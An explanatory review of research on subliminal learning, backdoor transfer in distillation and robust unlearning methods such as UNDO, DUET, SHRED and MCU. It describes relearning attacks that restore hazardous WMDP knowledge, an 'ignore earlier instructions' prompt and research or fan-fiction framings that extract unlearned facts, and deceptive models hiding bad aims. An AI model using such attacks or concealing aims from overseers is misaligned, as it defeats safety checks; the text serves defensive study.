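A student can acquire some of its teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on these numbers may then name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the models were initialised independently.

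They explain it by the shared starting weights, and a simplified version of the argument shows how this could work. Let w be the shared weights and w + d the teacher's, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any training input, the outputs of the two models differ by about Jd, where J is the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

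η JᵀJ d,

where η is the learning rate. The component of this step along d is proportional to ‖Jd‖², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher whatever the inputs are about, as long as the two models' outputs differ on them.

A backdoor may not meet that condition. If some part of d affects the outputs only when the trigger is present, it adds nothing to Jd on ordinary inputs, and training on those inputs does not move the student along it. A love of cats needs no trigger, so it can influence the teacher's choice of numbers on any prompt. If so, a backdoor with a rare trigger would transfer only to the extent that it also changes the teacher's ordinary outputs. This would fit both the failures in De Muri and colleagues' tests and the partial successes in those of Mansurov and colleagues. Nobody has measured this effect in their teachers, so the explanation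 remains a conjecture.

Later work has found some transfer between models that do not share a base. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small language models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students came to favour that animal more than any control student did, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When both the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data differed, the share fell to 19% and the median gain to 0.8 points. Between models of different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. Earlier work cited in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) suggests that transfer between different models also depends less on special conditions when the prompts cover a broad range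 of subjects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the model's own weights, but Tang and colleagues also found it after fine-tuning all the weights.

When a student trains on logits, the probabilities the teacher gives to animal names explain much of the transfer. Tang and colleagues screened the training text for references to the animal, but the teacher's probabilities still included its name as a possible next word. When they removed animal names from the calculation, the transfer dropped sharply, though not to zero. Small probabilities like these can also leak knowledge that a teacher has supposedly unlearned.

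Shared starting weights may explain part of the pattern in Mansurov and colleagues' results. After logit distillation on Dolly, the four triggers worked on 41.3% of prompts in students that matched the teacher's size and starting checkpoint, and on 20.8% in smaller students, which started from a different checkpoint. The two groups differ in both size and checkpoint, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. A shared checkpoint was not sufficient, because the same-size students acquired almost nothing from text alone. It was also unnecessary for transferring benchmark knowledge, since the smaller Qwen student gained at least as much as the larger one from the number sequences.

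All the language-model students in the backdoor tests had been trained before distillation and could already refuse, so a weak signal from the teacher might be enough to make them refuse in a new situation. A student with random weights would have to learn what a refusal is from the teacher's outputs, but it would also have no learned tendency to ignore odd strings that the backdoor would need to overcome. The tests on trained students therefore do not show whether starting from random weights would make a language model safer.

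## Distilling an unlearned model, 2025 and 2026

In unlearning experiments presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Lee and colleagues compared a language model that starts from random weights with one that starts from trained weights, a comparison missing from the backdoor tests. They trained both students on the same teacher until their outputs nearly matched. Only the student that started from random weights was then hard to retrain in the unwanted ability.

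### Same outputs, different weights

Lee and colleagues first trained a model of about 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens of text, half English and half Korean. They trained a second model of the same design, the oracle, only on English. They then trained two students to match the oracle's full output probabilities on both English and Korean text. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. By the end, the KL divergence from the oracle was close to zero for both students, so both handled Korean as badly as the oracle did.

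The relearning attack fine-tuned all three models on about 8 million tokens of Korean, at ten learning rates. At every rate, the student that started from the bilingual weights regained Korean much faster than the oracle. The student that started from random weights relearned at about the oracle's pace. A test on a 300-million-parameter model, using arithmetic instead of Korean, gave the same result.

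This was the most favorable case for unlearning by fine-tuning on outputs. Such methods try to approximate the outputs of a model that never learned the subject, and here the student could copy those outputs directly. The student still kept something in its weights that made Korean easy to recover.

A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is a × b, where a stands for knowledge of Korean and b for a switch that lets the knowledge reach the output. Suppose b is 0, so the output is 0 whatever a is. An attacker who wants an output of 1 takes one training step to reduce ½(ab − 1)², with a learning rate of 0.01. The step raises b by 0.01 × a and leaves a unchanged. If a is 5, b rises to 0.05 and the output to 0.25. If a is only 0.1, b rises to 0.001 and the output to 0.0001.

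The toy model also shows why more training on the oracle's outputs may not help. Once b is 0, a receives no training signal, so the knowledge stays in place. Real networks have no single switch, but a hidden ability that no longer affects the output is hard to remove for the same reason as the silent backdoor channels in Neural Attention Distillation.

### Unlearn-and-Distill

The owner of a bilingual model has no oracle to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used the original model as the teacher, after ordinary unlearning by one of three methods:

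- Gradient Difference (GradDiff) raises the model's error on the forget set, as described earlier.
- MaxEnt pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards equal probabilities for all tokens.
- RMU pushes the model's inner activations on the forget set in a random direction and holds those on the retain set in place.

Unlearning takes little compute. In 100 training steps, MaxEnt raised the model's average loss on Korean text from 3.47 to 12.38, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Most of the compute goes into distilling the result into a randomly initialised student of the same design, which trained on the same text as the original model for the same number of steps. The Korean text could stay in the training data because the teacher gives nearly equal probabilities to every token on it, so the student learns little Korean from the teacher's outputs.

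Under attack, these students relearned much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning. In some cases they relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on data filtered to remove all the Korean or all the multiplication and division. A developer who already plans to distil a model could add an unlearning step first with little extra work.

Distillation made the RMU model more robust on arithmetic, but less so than in the other cases. Lee and colleagues suggest that this was because the teacher was poorer. The RMU teacher answered 62% of additions and subtractions correctly and still got 6.8% of multiplications and divisions right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. A teacher that still gets some multiplications right probably also gives the correct answer a raised probability when it answers wrongly, and a student trained on its logits can learn from that.

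### UNDO

UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, is a cheaper version that starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. Each weight w becomes

(1 − α) w + α β n,

where n is a random number of the kind used to initialise a network. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls the amount of damage, and β scales the noise. Take a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. With α and β both at 1, nothing of the old weight remains and the student starts from random initialisation.

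In this example, shrinking takes 0.30 off the weight and the noise adds only 0.012. Lee and colleagues found that α affected robustness much more than β did, and in their largest experiment they set β to 0. Every weight then shrinks by the same factor, so the student starts with the teacher's weights, scaled down. If different starting weights help to block hidden traits, as the work on subliminal learning suggests, UNDO provides only part of that protection because its student is not a fresh model.

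Distillation then repairs the student until it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. Lee and colleagues measured the benefit with a robustness score:

R = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

where P is each model's performance on the forget task after the relearning attack. Suppose the attack brings the unlearned model back to 90% accuracy at multiplication, the model trained on filtered data to 50%, and the UNDO student to 70%. The score is (70 − 90)/(50 − 90) = 0.5. A score of 0 means that UNDO added nothing to ordinary unlearning, and a score of 1 means that it did as well as filtering.

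More damage made the student more robust but also lengthened the repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and an α of 0.2 made a noticeable difference. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of full data filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute and labels on only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The compute figure excludes training the original model, so UNDO saves compute only for a developer who already has a model and would otherwise retrain it.

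Lee and colleagues also tested SAM and RepNoise, two methods designed to resist relearning. SAM trains the model toward weights at which small changes make little difference to the outputs, and RepNoise adds noise to the inner activations for the forget set. Both lost much of their effect over a 500-step attack. UNDO, with α at 0.6, resisted the attack better in both the Korean and the arithmetic tests.

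### The WMDP test

Korean and multiplication are convenient stand-ins because researchers can train a small model with or without them. For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues used the biology and cybersecurity questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark on subjects close to hazardous knowledge. They applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters.

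Google trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens. The repair used 300 million tokens from other sources, or 0.015% of that amount, which was too few to fix heavy damage.

| α | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

Random guessing would score 0.25 on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, so Lee and colleagues settled on an α of 0.25. They attacked the models with several mixtures of training data and question formats, and in some attacks they shrank the weights slightly first. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, whether the first step was MaxEnt or RMU. But it also lowered MMLU scores by several points, and with this loss counted, it had no clear lead over SAM and RepNoise.

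Lee and colleagues blame the short repair and expect that an AI company could afford a longer one. In the small experiments, repairing a student damaged at α = 0.6 took text equal to about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The same percentages of Gemma-2-2B's pretraining data would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what Lee and colleagues used. The WMDP results therefore leave open whether UNDO works well on a model of realistic size. No independent replication appears to have been published, and it is unclear whether any AI developer uses the method.

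### Whether it amounts to data filtering

In online discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that Unlearn-and-Distill amounts to data filtering followed by distillation. The commenter reasoned that an RMU teacher produces noise on text it detects as harmful and behaves like the original model on everything else, so a developer could get the same effect by distilling the original model and using a classifier to skip the harmful text.

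Addie Foote, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the original model would leak the forgotten facts even on harmless text. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that a company has a data centre in town Y, and deletes every sentence that mentions it. A harmless sentence about the company's other data centre, in town Z, may remain. When the original model, acting as the teacher, predicts the place name in that sentence, it gives both towns a high probability, and the student learns about both. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise a 3 from pictures of other digits in much the same way.

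A preliminary experiment supports Foote's point. The team removed the forget data from the distillation text but kept the original teacher. On TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, the student still did well on the removed material. The same procedure worked when the forget data was Korean and the remaining text was English, probably because the teacher's outputs on English text contain little information about Korean.

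The commenter answered that an RMU teacher might leak just as much. If its probabilities on harmless text are almost the same as the original model's, its probabilities on the sentence about town Z will still reveal town Y. The disagreement depends on whether unlearning also changes the teacher's smaller probabilities on text that looks harmless, which neither side had measured.

In an experiment with TinyStories, the team made a small teacher unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, then distilled its logits into a small student. A relearning attack succeeded on the student, which the team says would not have happened with data filtering. This suggests that unlearning doesn't always change the teacher's outputs enough. It also counts against treating Unlearn-and-Distill as a reliable substitute for filtering, especially when the forgotten subject is closely mixed with what the model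 should keep.

The team also stressed that unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. The commenter pointed out that a classifier trained on an equally small sample could make those decisions automatically. A stronger argument for unlearning is that a developer can test the teacher's behaviour and adjust it before committing compute to distillation. With filtering, the developer can see the effect on the model only after training. This advantage is limited, though, because a teacher can behave well in tests and still pass on what it was meant to unlearn through its output probabilities.

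The commenter was also disappointed that UNDO needs about 30% of the compute for full training to reach a robustness score of 50%. A more attractive method would get close to full robustness with about 1%. The team replied that the attack was unusually strong, since even the model that had never seen multiplication or division reached about 50% accuracy under it. Distillation was also surprisingly slow in these experiments, taking about as much compute as pretraining. The team suspected that a different temperature would have sped it up, or that they had trained the original models too briefly for a fair comparison. The commenter conceded that a light run of UNDO could still be useful as a trial before a compute-intensive full distillation.

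### Whether robust unlearning can be cheap

Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, later concluded that robust unlearning may be impossible with current training methods unless it uses a lot of compute. He argues that the same weights in a network support many abilities at once, so removing one ability means rebuilding much of what the others rely on. He thinks a method must damage the network heavily to have any chance against a determined attacker, and that even then it may fail. Lee bases this argument on the repeated failure of methods that use less compute and on the oracle-matching experiment, and doesn't offer it as a proof.

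Several methods from 2026 use distillation without giving the student fresh weights. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses the original model as the teacher and instructs it to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. The student starts from the same weights and, without seeing the instruction, learns to reproduce the teacher's highest logits for the first token of each answer. After the student trained on 100 questions about the books and 100 on other subjects, its score for matching the correct answers to 500 Harry Potter questions fell from 40.0 to 6.0, while its MMLU score barely changed.

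Zhong and colleagues then told the models to ignore earlier instructions. The teacher's score rose from 4.5 to 37.6, while the student's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. Distillation had evidently moved the instruction's effect into the weights. But when they presented the questions as academic research or fan fiction, the student still revealed the information in 36% of attempts. They did not try a relearning attack, but because the student starts from the original weights, the oracle-matching result gives good reason to expect that one would work. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) proposes combining the target model's outputs with those of two auxiliary models, then fine-tuning the target model to match the result, so it has the same weakness in principle.

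*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the original weights and has been tested for relearning. It trains the model to copy its own earlier predictions on the forget texts, but sets the target for the actual next token to zero at the half of the positions where the model gave that token the lowest probability. These positions tend to hold names, dates and other specific facts, while the rest hold ordinary grammar, which the model should keep.

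The test used facts about invented authors. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models for 200 steps on 40 of the 400 forgotten examples and measured the average probability of the correct answers. It rose by 0.15 after SHRED and by 0.67 after RMU, compared with 0.05 in a model that had never seen the facts. SHRED therefore seems to leave some of the knowledge behind, but much less than RMU. The attack also used far less text than the 8 million tokens of Korean that Lee and colleagues used.

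The most serious challenge to Lee's pessimism comes from a method without distillation. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, examined the directions in which a model's inner activations vary across the forget texts. Unlearning mostly changed the activations along a few dominant directions, where the variation is greatest. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the changes along minor directions. In their simplified theory, the share that an attack reverses is about

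1 − exp(−c σ² T),

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, an attack that has undone 99% of the change along the first will have undone only about 4.5% along the second.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They tested it on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker retrained the model on 80% of the forget set, and the test covered only the other 20%, so a higher score should reflect knowledge still in the weights. They combined MCU with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and with CIR, which removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

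| Method | After unlearning | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

*Accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity questions. The original model scored 57.6%.*

MCU helped little by itself, but combined with CIR it kept accuracy after the attack fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's MMLU score fell by 0.4 points, to 64.7%, a much smaller loss than UNDO caused in Gemma-2-2B. These results suggest that robustness may not require rebuilding most of the network.

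Xiao and colleagues' results don't yet refute Lee. They did not include UNDO in their main comparison. They also had no model that had never learned about cybersecurity, which would have shown how much an attacker could gain from the retraining data alone. By their formula, a long enough attack would also reverse the changes along minor directions. They argue that this would fail in practice because the training signals along those directions differ from text to text and largely cancel out. A longer attack with more varied data would test that argument.

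### Deceptive models

Lee has also suggested, as an untested conjecture, distilling a model that behaves well while hiding bad aims. A student that starts with random weights would be trained only on the good behaviour, so it might learn that behaviour without the hidden aims.

Distilling a deceptive model would remove its hidden aims only if those aims had no effect on its outputs during distillation, including the small probabilities. The backdoor experiments give some reason to doubt this, since logit distillation passed a tendency to refuse to some students whose training data contained no refusals of that kind. Sequence distillation would hide more of the teacher's probabilities from the student, but it would not help if the teacher's text itself reflected the bad aims. An UNDO student would test the idea less well than one with random weights, because it starts with part of the deceptive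 model's weights.
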